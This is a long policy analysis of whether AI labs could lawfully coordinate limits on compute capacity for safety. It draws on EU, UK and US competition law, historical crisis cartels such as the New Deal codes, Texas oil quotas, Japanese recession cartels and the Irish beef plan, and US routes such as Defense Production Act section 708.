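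The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are slightly more generous. They count benefits that customers get from using a product, such as better-tasting vegetables, and what customers would willingly pay to help others, for instance by choosing furniture made from sustainably grown wood. Benefits to society as a whole count only to the extent that they reach the product's own customers. In the Commission's examples, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton get little from cleaner water where the cotton grows, so that benefit counts only if they would pay extra for it.

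AI is closer to the fuel example. The victims of a catastrophe would include people who use AI and the employees of businesses that rent compute. But the more widely a benefit is spread, the smaller the customers' share is likely to be. Future generations would count only to the extent that today's customers would pay to protect them. This excludes much of what worries people who fear human extinction. The companies could survey their customers, but the Commission warns firms not to project their own preferences onto buyers.

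Britain applies a similar rule but makes one large exception, for agreements that help fight climate change. Under the *Green agreements guidance*, which the British competition authority (the CMA) published in October 2023, firms in such agreements may be able to count the benefits to all UK consumers. Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance* quotes the authority's reason, the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change." For other environmental agreements, Fieldfisher explains, firms can count only the part of the wider benefit that reaches the product's own customers.

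Neither document clearly covers an AI safety agreement. The British one covers only environmental agreements. The European one is broader, as Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* points out, and its definition of sustainability includes human rights, resilient infrastructure and the needs of future generations. A lab could reasonably argue that preventing a catastrophe falls within that definition. But it would gain little, because the guidelines' favorable treatment of sustainability standards doesn't extend to agreements that limit output.

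The CMA's reason for the climate exception would apply at least as well to a risk of human extinction, which would also be an exceptional harm to everyone. But the CMA would have to extend the exception to a danger that, unlike climate change, has no accepted measure. Businesses can ask the CMA for informal guidance on an environmental agreement before they sign it. The Commission can issue guidance letters on novel questions, so a group of labs could at least ask for one.

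### A compute limit and the four conditions

To get an exemption for a cap on compute, the companies would first have to show that it promotes technical or economic progress. This would be difficult because the cap is meant to slow technical progress. They could argue that avoiding accidents is a form of economic progress, since the Commission has accepted that argument for avoiding pollution. The argument is plausible, but they would need concrete and verifiable evidence, including an estimate of how much harm the cap would prevent.

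The cap is most likely to fail the requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. In the example with four firms, the joint limit removes 24 units of capacity and costs buyers 1,248. To compensate them, it must spare the buyers themselves harm worth at least 52 per unit removed (1,248 ÷ 24). The agreement was good for society as a whole once the harm per unit exceeded 28, because that calculation also included the firms' extra profit, which European law doesn't count as a benefit to consumers.

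The table shows how much total harm each unit must do for buyers to break even. That amount rises quickly if most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers.

| Buyers' share of the harm | Harm per unit needed to compensate buyers |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52 |
| Three-quarters | 69 |
| Half | 104 |
| One-quarter | 208 |

In the example, the best amount of capacity is zero once the harm reaches 80 per unit. So if buyers bear less than 65% of the harm, the companies could qualify for an exemption only when compute was so dangerous that nobody should build any. A milder limit would not solve this, because buyers would pay the higher price on more units. If the companies cut capacity only from 64 units to 60, buyers would lose 248, so each unit removed would have to spare them harm worth 62. Extending Britain's climate exception to AI would help, because it would also count harm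 to people who don't buy compute.

The companies would have a better argument that they needed to act together. The Commission recognizes that firms may hold back from a worthwhile change because rivals that didn't make it would gain, and the companies face the same problem. They would find it harder to justify limiting compute rather than halting only the models that failed a safety test. They could answer that compute is easier to check. That might persuade a regulator if the narrower halt couldn't be enforced, but the regulator would probably want someone to try it first.

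Existing regulation could weaken the case further. According to the European Commission, firms can't claim that an agreement is indispensable for meeting a legal duty that each must already meet individually. An agreement might still qualify if it set a substantially higher standard than the law or achieved the law's goal sooner.

An agreement that covers a whole industry can still meet the last condition, that some competition must survive, if the firms compete vigorously on something important. Labs with equal amounts of compute could compete to make better use of it, and this might become the main form of competition. Price competition would be less reliable, because firms with no spare capacity have little reason to undercut each other. The Commission is also less concerned about short restrictions with no lasting effect. A six-month pause in training might qualify, but a six-month halt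 to construction could leave the market short of data centers for much longer.

The European Commission has exempted joint capacity cuts, such as those in synthetic fibers and Dutch bricks, but those industries had excess capacity. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, ended its analysis of a plan to close coal plants after finding that it didn't compensate buyers, since failing one condition was enough to rule out an exemption. A regulator could likewise reject a compute limit for failing a single condition.

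### A waiver stops at the border

The large AI companies sell to customers around the world, so permission from one government would not be enough. In 1988, the Court of Justice held that European law applied to a group of wood pulp producers because they had sold to customers in Europe. Some of them were American members of an export association that a U.S. statute exempted from antitrust law. The exemption did not conflict with European law, since it allowed the producers to cooperate but didn't require them to.

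American courts take a similar view. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law permitted their conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court let the case against them proceed because they could have obeyed both countries' laws. The "narrow waiver" that Amodei wants from Washington would therefore leave the companies exposed to EU and UK competition law.

The companies couldn't avoid European law by cutting only their American construction plans. European customers may get much of their compute from abroad, so a shortage in Texas could raise their prices. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the Court of Justice confirmed that EU law can apply to conduct elsewhere if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe. A worldwide limit by the largest providers would probably meet that test.

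Encouragement from a European government would not protect the companies. The European Commission says that firms remain liable if officials urge or help them to cooperate, but not if the law requires them to. An American law that imposed a cap would give the companies a better defense in Europe than a waiver that only allowed one, because under a waiver they could obey both legal systems by not agreeing to a cap. Britain has enforced its own competition law separately since leaving the EU, so an exemption that satisfied the Commission would not bind its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

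## What happened when governments let industries cut capacity together?

Governments have sometimes let struggling companies cut capacity together, although competition law normally forbids it. Economists call such an arrangement a crisis cartel. They also use the term for cartels that form in hard times without permission (Vitzilaiou 2011, *Crisis Cartels*), but the authorized ones are better precedents for a lawful limit on AI. Their record is mixed at best. Some raised prices, others barely affected them, and several "temporary" schemes lasted for decades. Most were also in industries with too much capacity, whereas AI companies have mostly had too little.

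### Why firms want to close plants together

When demand for a product collapses, an industry may have more plants than it can run at a profit. Each owner would like a competitor to close, because the plants that stay open can then charge higher prices. So every owner waits, and they all lose money.

Suppose four firms each own one plant that makes 16 units a year. Each plant must run at full output or not at all. Running it costs 20 per unit, which the owner saves by closing it. Demand has fallen, and the price is now 70 minus total output.

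| Plants open | Price | Yearly profit per open plant | Buyers' gain | Combined gain of buyers and firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | −224 | 2,048 | 1,152 |
| 3 | 22 | 32 | 1,152 | 1,248 |
| 2 | 38 | 288 | 512 | 1,088 |

With four plants open, each firm loses 224 a year. Closing one plant would make buyers and firms better off by a combined 96 a year, because its output costs more to produce than it is worth to buyers. But the firm that closes gets nothing, while the other three become profitable. If those three paid the fourth to leave, the losses could end at once.

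Without an agreement, the firm that survives may also be the one with the most patient bank or the most generous government, rather than the one with the lowest costs. The economists Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1985 that in a shrinking market, a large firm may leave before a small one that is no more efficient, because the small firm can stay profitable with less demand. *Should Crisis Cartels Exist amid Crises?* lists other arguments for a cartel, including more predictable prices and more money for research. Vitzilaiou adds, citing an OECD background note, that where a plant's unit costs fall as it produces more, several half-empty plants may cost buyers more than a few full ones.

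The main objection is that competition would remove the excess anyway. In the example, once one plant has closed, the remaining three make a profit and no other plant has to close. Three is also the best number for buyers and firms together. At best, a cartel would get there sooner, saving 96 for each year of waiting it avoids. But the firms make the most combined profit with two plants open, 576 compared with 96 for three. If they closed two, buyers and firms together would be 160 a year worse off than with three, for as long as the agreement lasted. An agreement that saved two years of waste could lose more than that over the next two years.

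Judges also have reason to be wary because most cartels could claim to be crisis cartels. When a chemical company asked for a lower fine because its industry was in trouble, a European court answered in 1992 that "as a general rule cartels come into being when a sector encounters problems."

### The American industrial codes, 1933–1935

The largest experiment with crisis cartels began in June 1933, when the U.S. Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration believed that low profits were making the Great Depression worse. Trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and a new agency, the National Recovery Administration, reviewed them. More than 500 industries came to have codes, including steel, lumber, mining and automobiles. The codes set prices and wages, fixed production quotas and restricted entry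 by new firms. In return for an exemption from antitrust law, companies had to let their workers unionize and bargain collectively.

The government relied heavily on the industries to police themselves, and many firms soon ignored the codes. In May 1935, less than two years after the program began, the Supreme Court ended it in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business, ruling that Congress had given the president too much power to make law.

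The U.S. government has since disowned the policy. In its submission to the OECD's *Crisis Cartels* (2011), a roundtable for competition officials, it quoted Christine Varney, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in a speech that the codes had led to "restricted output, higher prices, and reduced consumer purchasing power." It added that American law now makes no exception for cartels in a downturn. But this is the opinion of an agency that prosecutes cartels, and the submission does not measure the codes' effects.

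*New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004) is the best-known attempt to measure the effects of these New Deal policies. Ordinary economic theory predicts a strong recovery with low wages, but output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27% below it in 1939, while wages in several industries had risen well above trend. Cole and Ohanian compared a model of the economy in which firms could collude if they reached a wage deal with their workers with one in which firms competed. They concluded that the policies explained about 60% of the gap between actual output and its trend. A press account carried by the History News Network, *FDR's policies prolonged Depression by 7 years, UCLA economists calculate*, turned this into the claim that Roosevelt had delayed the recovery by seven years.

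They argue that a two-year program could have such a long effect because the government did little to stop collusion after the codes ended, and because a 1935 labor law strengthened the unions further. Serious antitrust enforcement returned only in the late 1930s.

Other economists dispute the result. Output grew by more than 8% a year between 1933 and 1937, which is hard to call stagnation, even though it started from a very low level. Gauti Eggertsson has argued that the codes helped because prices had been falling and interest rates were close to zero. If people expected prices to rise, they had a reason to spend sooner. A Levy Economics Institute policy brief written after the 2008 financial crisis also challenges Cole and Ohanian. Defenders of the New Deal tend to blame the slow recovery on too little public spending, though some agree that the industrial codes were a mistake.

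*How Government Prolonged the Depression*, a popular article by Cole and Ohanian, makes a weaker argument than the one based on their model. It notes that Americans worked less on average during the New Deal than in the years before Roosevelt took office. But the earlier average includes 1930, when the economy was still declining, and the later one starts when the economy was at its lowest point.

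Applying Cole and Ohanian's estimate to AI would be a mistake, even if the estimate is right. An early draft of their study concluded that the main damage came from allowing collusion only to firms that paid high wages, rather than from collusion itself. These firms then hired fewer people, and unemployed workers could not compete for jobs by accepting lower pay. An agreement to limit compute would not require firms to pay high wages. The codes are more useful as a warning about letting trade associations write their own rules.

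### Oil quotas in Texas

Texas limited its oil production for about 40 years, and its original reason was closer to the one AI companies would give. Many landowners could drill into the same underground pool, and each owned whatever oil came up through their own well, so they raced to pump it before their neighbors did. Rapid pumping reduced the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, which left some of it underground for good. Each owner's pumping damaged the pool for the others, much like the outside harm in the compute example.

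When the East Texas discovery flooded the market with oil, the Texas Railroad Commission, an elected body that regulated oil as well as railroads, ordered producers to cut back. Many refused, and a federal court rejected the orders because it thought their real purpose was to raise prices. Soon after, in August 1931, the governor sent the National Guard to shut down the wells. In 1932 the state legislature let the commission limit output to what the market would take, so it no longer had to justify cuts as a way to prevent physical waste.

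From then on, the commission estimated the demand for Texas oil each month and divided the total among the wells. The companies told the commission what they planned to buy, but the commission set the quotas. Some producers smuggled "hot oil" out of the state until Congress banned its interstate shipment in 1935. The price recovered to about a dollar a barrel by 1934, though a federal code for the oil industry also helped.

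The quotas were inefficient even under public control. The commission exempted wells with very low yields, and its allowances rewarded owners for having more wells, so they drilled thousands that nobody needed. Productive wells that cost less to run then stood idle for much of the month while expensive ones kept running. The commission was also not a neutral judge of the public interest, because its members answered to Texas voters, many of whom earned money from oil, while most of the customers lived elsewhere. A government that hosts the leading AI companies might similarly favor its own industry.

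The quotas restricted how much oil a company pumped rather than how many wells it could drill. Companies wasted money on idle wells, but Texas could raise output quickly, as it did when war disrupted supplies from the Middle East in 1967. In 1972 demand caught up, and the commission let nearly all wells run at full capacity. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how much companies use their chips, which a regulator could relax in a day, whereas a limit on building data centers would take years to reverse.

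### Japan's recession cartels

Japan has the longest record of legal cartels. American occupation officials wrote its strict Antimonopoly Law in 1947, and the Japanese government relaxed it in 1953, a year after the occupation ended. Companies in a slump could then apply to form a recession cartel that limited prices, output or capacity. Ohata and Kurosawa's *Policy transfer and its limits* describes how these cartels worked. The Fair Trade Commission, Japan's competition authority, had to approve each one. It usually published the members' names, what they could do together, for how long, and why. Firms outside the cartel could object at a public hearing, and the members were not allowed to try to drive them out.

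The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) preferred looser arrangements. It regarded "excessive" competition as a national weakness and often told companies informally how much to produce or build, usually at their request. MITI argued that these arrangements were not cartels, because the companies were following government advice. The Fair Trade Commission disagreed, but for many years it lacked the political strength to stop the practice.

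The Japanese parliament also passed more than 30 special laws that exempted particular industries or types of business. The law closest to a capacity agreement dates from 1978, when higher oil prices had left much of heavy industry unprofitable. If most of the firms in a depressed industry asked for help, MITI could draw up a plan to scrap plants and let the firms carry it out together, with the Fair Trade Commission's consent. The government supported the closures with loans and tax breaks. Fourteen industries took part, including shipbuilding, aluminum and synthetic fibers. Parliament replaced the law in 1983 with another that lasted until 1988.

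Japan's aluminum industry supports the view that such plans were unnecessary. Its smelters depended on expensive electricity, and nearly all of them had closed by the late 1980s, far more than the plans had called for. Market pressure alone may have been enough to remove the capacity, although the subsidies probably made the closures easier on workers.

*Evaluating Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan (1957-1988)* (Weinstein, 1995) studied how legal cartels and MITI's informal guidance affected prices. According to *Competition in Japan* (Porter and Sakakibara, 2004), it found that they generally raised prices only slightly and had no effect on profit margins.

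There are at least two ways to explain it. The cartels may have been weak, because members cheated or outsiders took the business members gave up. Or the government may have approved them mainly in industries where prices were already falling. A cartel that stopped a price from falling by 10% would have made a large difference, but a simple before-and-after comparison would show no change. Careful statistical work can reduce this problem but not remove it.

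Porter and Sakakibara think Japan's cartels did more damage over the long run. In a study of 77 internationally traded products, they found that industries with more cartels went on to have a smaller share of world exports. The most successful industries, such as cars and electronics, had almost no cartels. But the government approved cartels for struggling industries, so poor prospects may have led to the cartels rather than the other way around. Porter and Sakakibara themselves cite evidence that Japanese industrial policy favored slow-growing sectors.

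Their example of Japan's car industry is more persuasive. In the early 1960s MITI wanted to combine the country's car makers into three groups, each with its own type of vehicle. The companies refused, and new firms, including Honda, entered the market. If the ministry had been able to enforce its plan, it would have kept out Honda, one of Japan's most successful manufacturers.

Japan's legal deadlines were less effective than they looked. The special laws usually lasted one to five years, and extensions needed parliament's approval, which it often gave. A 1955 law on "temporary measures" for coal mining was still in force in 1991. Makers of synthetic resin had recession cartels in 1959, 1966, 1972, 1977 and 1982. By contrast, camera makers formed one in 1965 that lasted nine months, and went on to dominate the world market. A short cartel may do little lasting harm to an industry that has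 other reasons to compete.

### European fibers and bricks

Europe's producers of synthetic fibers took 12 years to reach an agreement the European Commission would accept. In 1972, the ten largest polyester makers asked the Commission to allow a crisis cartel, and it refused. In June 1978, 11 producers agreed to cut surplus capacity, but the Commission objected again, and they had to renegotiate. The renewed plan would reduce European capacity by half a million tons, according to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The Commission approved an agreement in July 1984.

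The Commission would let rivals coordinate plant closures, but not share out sales or fix prices. Under the test that emerged, as Vitzilaiou summarizes it, the excess capacity must be structural, meaning that it will outlast an ordinary recession, and the firms must agree only on how to remove it. They must also meet Article 101's usual four conditions. The distinction is sensible, but as the earlier example with four firms showed, prices can rise when companies limit capacity, even if they never discuss prices. In 1980, a member of Parliament asked the British trade minister, Sally Oppenheim, what the fiber agreement would do to prices, and she replied that she could not predict it, according to Hansard.

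In April 1994 the European Commission approved a plan by a large number of Dutch brick makers to close surplus plants. Eight years later Christoph Konrad, a German member of the European Parliament, complained about the results in a written question, *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry*. He alleged that prices had since risen dramatically, that a few companies now dominated the market, and that they boycotted outsiders. He also said the approval covered common bricks, while the Dutch industry mostly made the more expensive facing bricks. These are a politician's accusations rather than findings, but they point to a real difficulty with approving plant closures, which a regulator can't easily reverse if it changes its mind.

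### Paying Irish beef processors to leave

The Irish beef plan is the clearest example of firms paying rivals to close. A 1998 study for the Irish government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the remaining firms compensating those that left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions. In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society to carry out the plan.

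The European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) describes a plan for enough Irish beef processors to leave the industry to remove about 25% of capacity, or 420,000 cattle a year. Those that left would shut their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years, and not compete in Ireland for two. The firms that stayed would pay for this through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual number and €11 for each one above it. A processor that normally slaughtered 50,000 cattle would owe €100,000 a year, or €210,000 if it expanded to 60,000.

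The society argued that the plan did not restrict output, because the remaining plants could meet all demand and set their own prices. About 90% of that demand came from abroad, and four big retailers had strong bargaining power at home. The Court of Justice still ruled that the plan restricted competition by object. Without it, firms that wanted higher profits would have had to compete harder or merge. The €11 levy discouraged successful processors from growing, and the rules on land and equipment kept new ones from taking over the empty plants. The firms could rely on their wish to rescue the industry only when claiming an exemption.

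The society never won that claim. The Irish High Court had ruled in 2006 that the plan didn't meet the conditions for an exemption, though it also thought the plan didn't need one. The Court of Justice then ruled that the plan did need an exemption, and the case went back to the High Court. According to *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, an account by Ireland's competition authority, the society withdrew its claim in January 2011, before the High Court could rule again, and agreed to make a substantial contribution to the authority's legal costs. The dispute had lasted more than seven years. The case produced no measurement of how the closures would have affected prices.

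Political support helped Greek fish farmers even less than it had helped the processors. In late 2008 five leading companies told the Greek competition authority that they planned to coordinate weekly sales and target prices for six months, because a glut of sea bream had pushed prices below cost. The minister responsible for food supported them. The authority fined them a total of about €678,000, reasoning that they were propping up prices rather than restructuring the industry. Vitzilaiou, who represented one of the companies, thinks the European approach is too rigid for a severe crisis, when an ordinary slump may not correct itself. That is a fair point about Greece in 2010, but this case is a poor test of it because the companies planned to set prices every week.

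A European plan to cut steel capacity failed for a different reason. In December 1993 the European Commission allowed steelmakers to share the cost of closing plants, as part of a larger effort to cut at least 19 million tons of capacity in return for financial help. Hansard (1994) records that by November 1994 the industry had not made the cuts, and ministers learned that most of the support would end. The Independent reported that in many cases governments had already paid subsidies without getting the closures. Steel prices had also begun to recover, giving companies a reason to keep their plants.

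### AI has the opposite problem

The economic case for a crisis cartel depends on capacity being worth less than it costs. In the example at the start of this section, closing the fourth plant leaves buyers and firms better off in total, even if nobody else benefits. In the compute example, buyers value the units that a limit would remove at more than they cost, so the limit is wasteful unless it prevents enough harm to outsiders. A lab that asked for a crisis cartel while customers were waiting for chips could not show the kind of crisis that regulators have accepted.

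Regulators treat shortages differently from overcapacity. When hand sanitizer and other goods ran short early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many competition authorities published temporary rules on how rivals could work together, according to Oxera's *Crisis cartels* (2021). Those rules were mostly meant to secure supply. AI companies that wanted to limit capacity together would be asking the authorities to let them make a shortage worse.

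Estimates of how past cartels affected prices are a poor guide to how a compute limit would affect them. In the Japanese industries Weinstein studied, many firms had idle plants and could quietly produce more if the price rose. AI companies without spare chips couldn't do that, so a limit they kept to would probably raise prices more.

Paying a company to leave the industry would also achieve less in AI. A slaughterhouse is hard to move, and equipment shipped out of Ireland would not have competed with the remaining Irish plants. If an AI lab closed, its chips would be just as useful to the next owner. A buyout would reduce total AI capacity only if someone destroyed the chips or left them switched off, and the owner would want a lot of money to give up hardware worth billions of dollars.

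Texas is the exception because its regulators had a physical reason to restrain output even when customers wanted more oil. Each producer was damaging a field that others depended on. Engineers could measure the pressure in an oil field and estimate how much oil fast pumping would leave behind, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Texas also dropped the requirement to show physical waste within two years, which shows how easily a limit that begins as protection against harm can become a way to support prices.

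### What an AI limit could borrow

The strongest lesson is that someone other than the firms should decide how much capacity to cut in total. In the example with four plants, the firms would like to close two when closing one is enough. The American codes let trade associations draft their own limits, while in Texas a public body set them. The Texan system was wasteful, but voters could replace the commissioners and the legislature could change their powers. The members of a private agreement would answer only to their shareholders and the courts.

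How a limit divides capacity among firms matters nearly as much. The Irish levy would have made it expensive for even a very good processor to grow beyond its traditional size. If AI companies received quotas in proportion to the compute they already had, the 2026 ranking of labs might last for years, and a new lab with safer methods would have to buy quota to enter. MITI's plan for the car industry shows that officials can badly misjudge which companies deserve a place.

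An AI agreement could fairly easily copy the openness of Japan's recession cartels. Publishing the members, the terms and the reasons would let customers and smaller rivals object before the limit took effect. It would also make a side deal on prices harder to hide.

A limit needs an end date, but that isn't enough, because firms that benefit from the limit will lobby to renew it. Japanese coal miners had such a limit for 37 years. It would be better for an AI limit to end automatically unless an independent body found that a specific danger remained. Companies then couldn't extend it just by showing that they would lose money without it. Even that might not be enough, because AI will always pose some danger and some expert will always be willing to testify about it.

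A company should receive any reward for limiting capacity only after it has done so. Under the European steel plan, some firms took help offered in return for closures and kept their plants. If a government gave AI labs subsidies or legal immunity for a promise to build less, the labs could likewise take the benefits and build anyway, particularly if demand rose before they had cancelled any projects.

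Finally, a limit has to apply to total capacity rather than the number of machines. When Japanese weavers of synthetic cloth scrapped old looms in the mid-1980s and replaced them with new ones, total capacity rose because the new looms were more productive. A limit on the number of AI chips would likewise let computing power grow as companies replaced old chips with faster ones.

### If the AI boom ends in a bust

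An investment bust would make AI look much more like the industries in these cases. If chip rents kept falling and revenue disappointed investors for a year or two, the hyperscalers might own far more capacity than they could sell, and those with large debts might be losing money. Each would then want the others to stop building first. Some executives would probably describe a joint cut as a rescue and a safety measure.

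But an AI surplus might not last long enough to count as structural. Suppose the industry has 100 units of chips, each of which lasts five years, and demand suddenly falls to 80. If nobody buys more chips, about 20 units wear out over the next year. If demand also grows by 25% over that year, supply and demand meet at 90 units after about six months. A steel mill can last for decades, so surplus steel capacity takes much longer to disappear. The AI surplus would last longer if companies had to accept chips they had already ordered, or if demand stopped growing. The buildings and power connections would also outlast the chips. A regulator would still have good reason to wait before approving a cartel.

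A bust would also weaken the safety argument for limiting construction, because companies would be building less anyway. The danger might instead come from cheap compute, which would let small or careless developers train models they could not have afforded during the shortage. An agreement among the big companies to stop building would do little about that. Buying up idle chips and switching them off might help, but it would look almost exactly like the oil companies' program to take surplus gasoline off the market in the 1930s.

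AI companies would find it easiest to agree on a limit in a slump, when they would give up little by signing. A regulator would also have the most trouble believing then that safety was the reason. When demand recovered, the limit would start to cost the companies money, and they would have the same reason to abandon it that European steelmakers had in 1994.

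## Which existing legal routes could authorize a limit in the United States?

Japan's parliament passed laws specifically to let depressed industries scrap plants together. The United States has no such law for AI, so companies that wanted a lawful limit today would have to use procedures that Congress, the courts and the antitrust agencies created for other reasons. Most of these procedures can protect talks about safety but not a promise to build less. A government would have to order a capacity limit, or at least formally approve and supervise it.

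| Route | Who must act | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | In practice, action by the department | Suits by customers and states, a change of mind | Safety talks |
| FTC advisory opinion | Federal Trade Commission | Action by the commission while the opinion stands | Justice Department, customers, states | Safety talks |
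| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by notifying both agencies | The per se rule and triple damages | Suits for actual damages | Joint safety research and testing |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | The President, a senior official and the Attorney General | Federal and state antitrust claims | Foreign law, anything outside the approved terms | Safety talks, and possibly a capacity limit |
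| State program | A state legislature and a supervising agency | Federal antitrust claims | Other states' laws, foreign law | A capacity limit, mostly inside that state |
| Joint lobbying | The companies | Antitrust claims over the lobbying and the resulting law | Any limit the companies adopt themselves | Asking for a capacity limit |
| Binding federal duty | Congress | Claims over what the law requires | Anything beyond what it requires | A capacity limit |

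In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law already lets AI companies do more joint safety work than the calls for a waiver imply. That is probably right about safety work, but a joint limit on compute would be much harder to justify under existing law.

### Asking the antitrust agencies first

A company unsure whether a plan is legal can describe it in writing to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department says whether it would currently challenge the plan, or declines to say. It can later change its position, though its regulations state that it has never brought criminal charges against a company that disclosed everything and received a favorable letter. The letter does not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing.

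The Justice Department can move quickly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days of getting the information it needed. In July 2020 it cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about their factories and raw materials so they could make antibody treatments sooner. The plan concerned capacity, but it was meant to expand production, and the companies promised not to share price information.

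The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions on questions that are new or that matter to the public. If the commissioners themselves issue an opinion, they won't act against a company that relies on it in good faith and promptly stops the conduct if they withdraw it. The commission makes no such promise about opinions from its staff.

Both procedures suit a well-defined safety project, such as testing one another's unreleased models. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert who was asked about AI safety agreements said that a business review letter "would seem well suited to the issue." Another wanted the agencies to answer such requests promptly. Felstead thinks a business review would burden the labs more than general guidelines would, presumably because the labs would have to submit a specific proposal.

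A limit on compute would fare much worse. A third expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel objected to officials weighing lost competition against safety benefits, partly because the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers may forbid it. If officials have to ignore safety, they would see only an agreement to produce less. They could still choose not to challenge it, but others could. The Justice Department also publishes requests along with its answers, so an unfavorable answer would give customers' lawyers a description of the plan and official reasons for thinking it illegal.

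Current officials also seem unlikely to help. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The following month, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies' real aim was protection from competitors.

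### Joint research

Congress passed the first version of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* in 1984, when many people feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from doing research together. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organizations in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, not the per se rule. If the members also notify both antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. Both protections apply under federal and state antitrust law.

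In the example with four firms, this would cut the damages from 2,880 to 960. The firms would still owe more than the 576 the limit added to their profits, but single damages would deter them much less than triple damages.

The companies don't need anyone's approval to use the act, which makes it the easiest of these routes. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. A joint laboratory that tested each member's models for dangerous abilities would be a good candidate.

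A capacity limit would not qualify, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict what members produce outside the venture, along with most restrictions on their outside research. It also excluded exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need. If the members of the joint laboratory promised to stop adding chips, that promise would get no protection, even if their joint testing did.

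The companies might try to get around this by building one large data center together and agreeing on its size. They could decide how much the shared site produced, because the exclusion covers only production outside the venture. But the agreement would limit very little unless it also restricted them from building other data centers, and then the exclusion would apply.

The protection for standards covers an organization that develops them through an open process with a balance of interests and a right of appeal, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part. So Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages over a rule adopted by the safety standards body they plan to launch.

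### A national defense agreement

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing federal law that comes closest to what the companies would need. It lets competitors cooperate at the President's request, with protection from antitrust law. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get what it needed from industry. Most of the act's powers were due to end on September 30, 2025, but Congress had made the antitrust protection permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

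Only the government can start the process under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*. The President must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programs. A senior Senate-confirmed official then consults the companies, with the Attorney General's permission. Officials supervise the meetings and keep transcripts. Before an agreement can take effect, the senior official must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

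A company that keeps to the approved terms has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust claims under state and federal law. The company must prove that it qualifies, and the defense is available only if the government actively supervised the agreement. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Another provision would matter to companies that have already ordered large numbers of chips. A company that breaks a contract mainly because it was carrying out an approved agreement during an emergency has a defense if the supplier sues, though it must still do what it can to reduce the supplier's losses.

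The government used section 708 during the pandemic. President Trump delegated the authority in late March 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting in May. In August the agency put into effect an agreement that let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. The process took nearly five months, even in an undisputed emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the act defines national defense broadly enough to include preparing for national emergencies and recovering from them.

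It is uncertain whether section 708 could cover a limit on compute. The companies could argue that the President's finding must concern a threat but does not depend on whether the agreement raises or lowers output. A president who feared that new models could disable the power grid might reasonably say that slower growth in compute would protect critical infrastructure, which the act counts as part of national defense.

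But Congress put "expansion of production capacity and supply" in the section's title, and governments have used the section to secure things such as shipping and medical equipment, so a judge might refuse to treat it as permission to create a shortage. The Attorney General would also have to explain why halting specific dangerous models would not be enough. No court appears to have considered the question.

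The political obstacle is probably larger. This route needs a president who wants the limit and officials willing to supervise it for years. An administration that calls the companies' request an attempt to shut out competitors is unlikely to provide either. Under a different president, section 708 might let companies act before Congress could pass a new law.

### A limit run by a state

A state government can sometimes authorize what private companies can't legally do on their own. The leading case, *Parker v. Brown* (1943), concerned an output restriction. Under a California program for the 1940 raisin crop, growers could freely sell only 30% of their standard raisins. The rest went into pools controlled by a committee, which held raisins back to support the price. Most of the customers lived in other states. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the program would have been illegal as a private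 agreement, but upheld it because Congress had not written the Sherman Act to restrain state governments. It added that a state can't give companies immunity simply by authorizing them to break the law.

In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court set two conditions for companies that claim state-action immunity from antitrust law. The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California required wine producers to set resale prices and penalized wholesalers who charged less, but its program failed the second condition because no official checked whether the prices were reasonable. In later cases, the Court required supervisors to review the substance of a decision and to have the power to veto or change it, and it held that people who work in the industry can't be the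 only supervisors.

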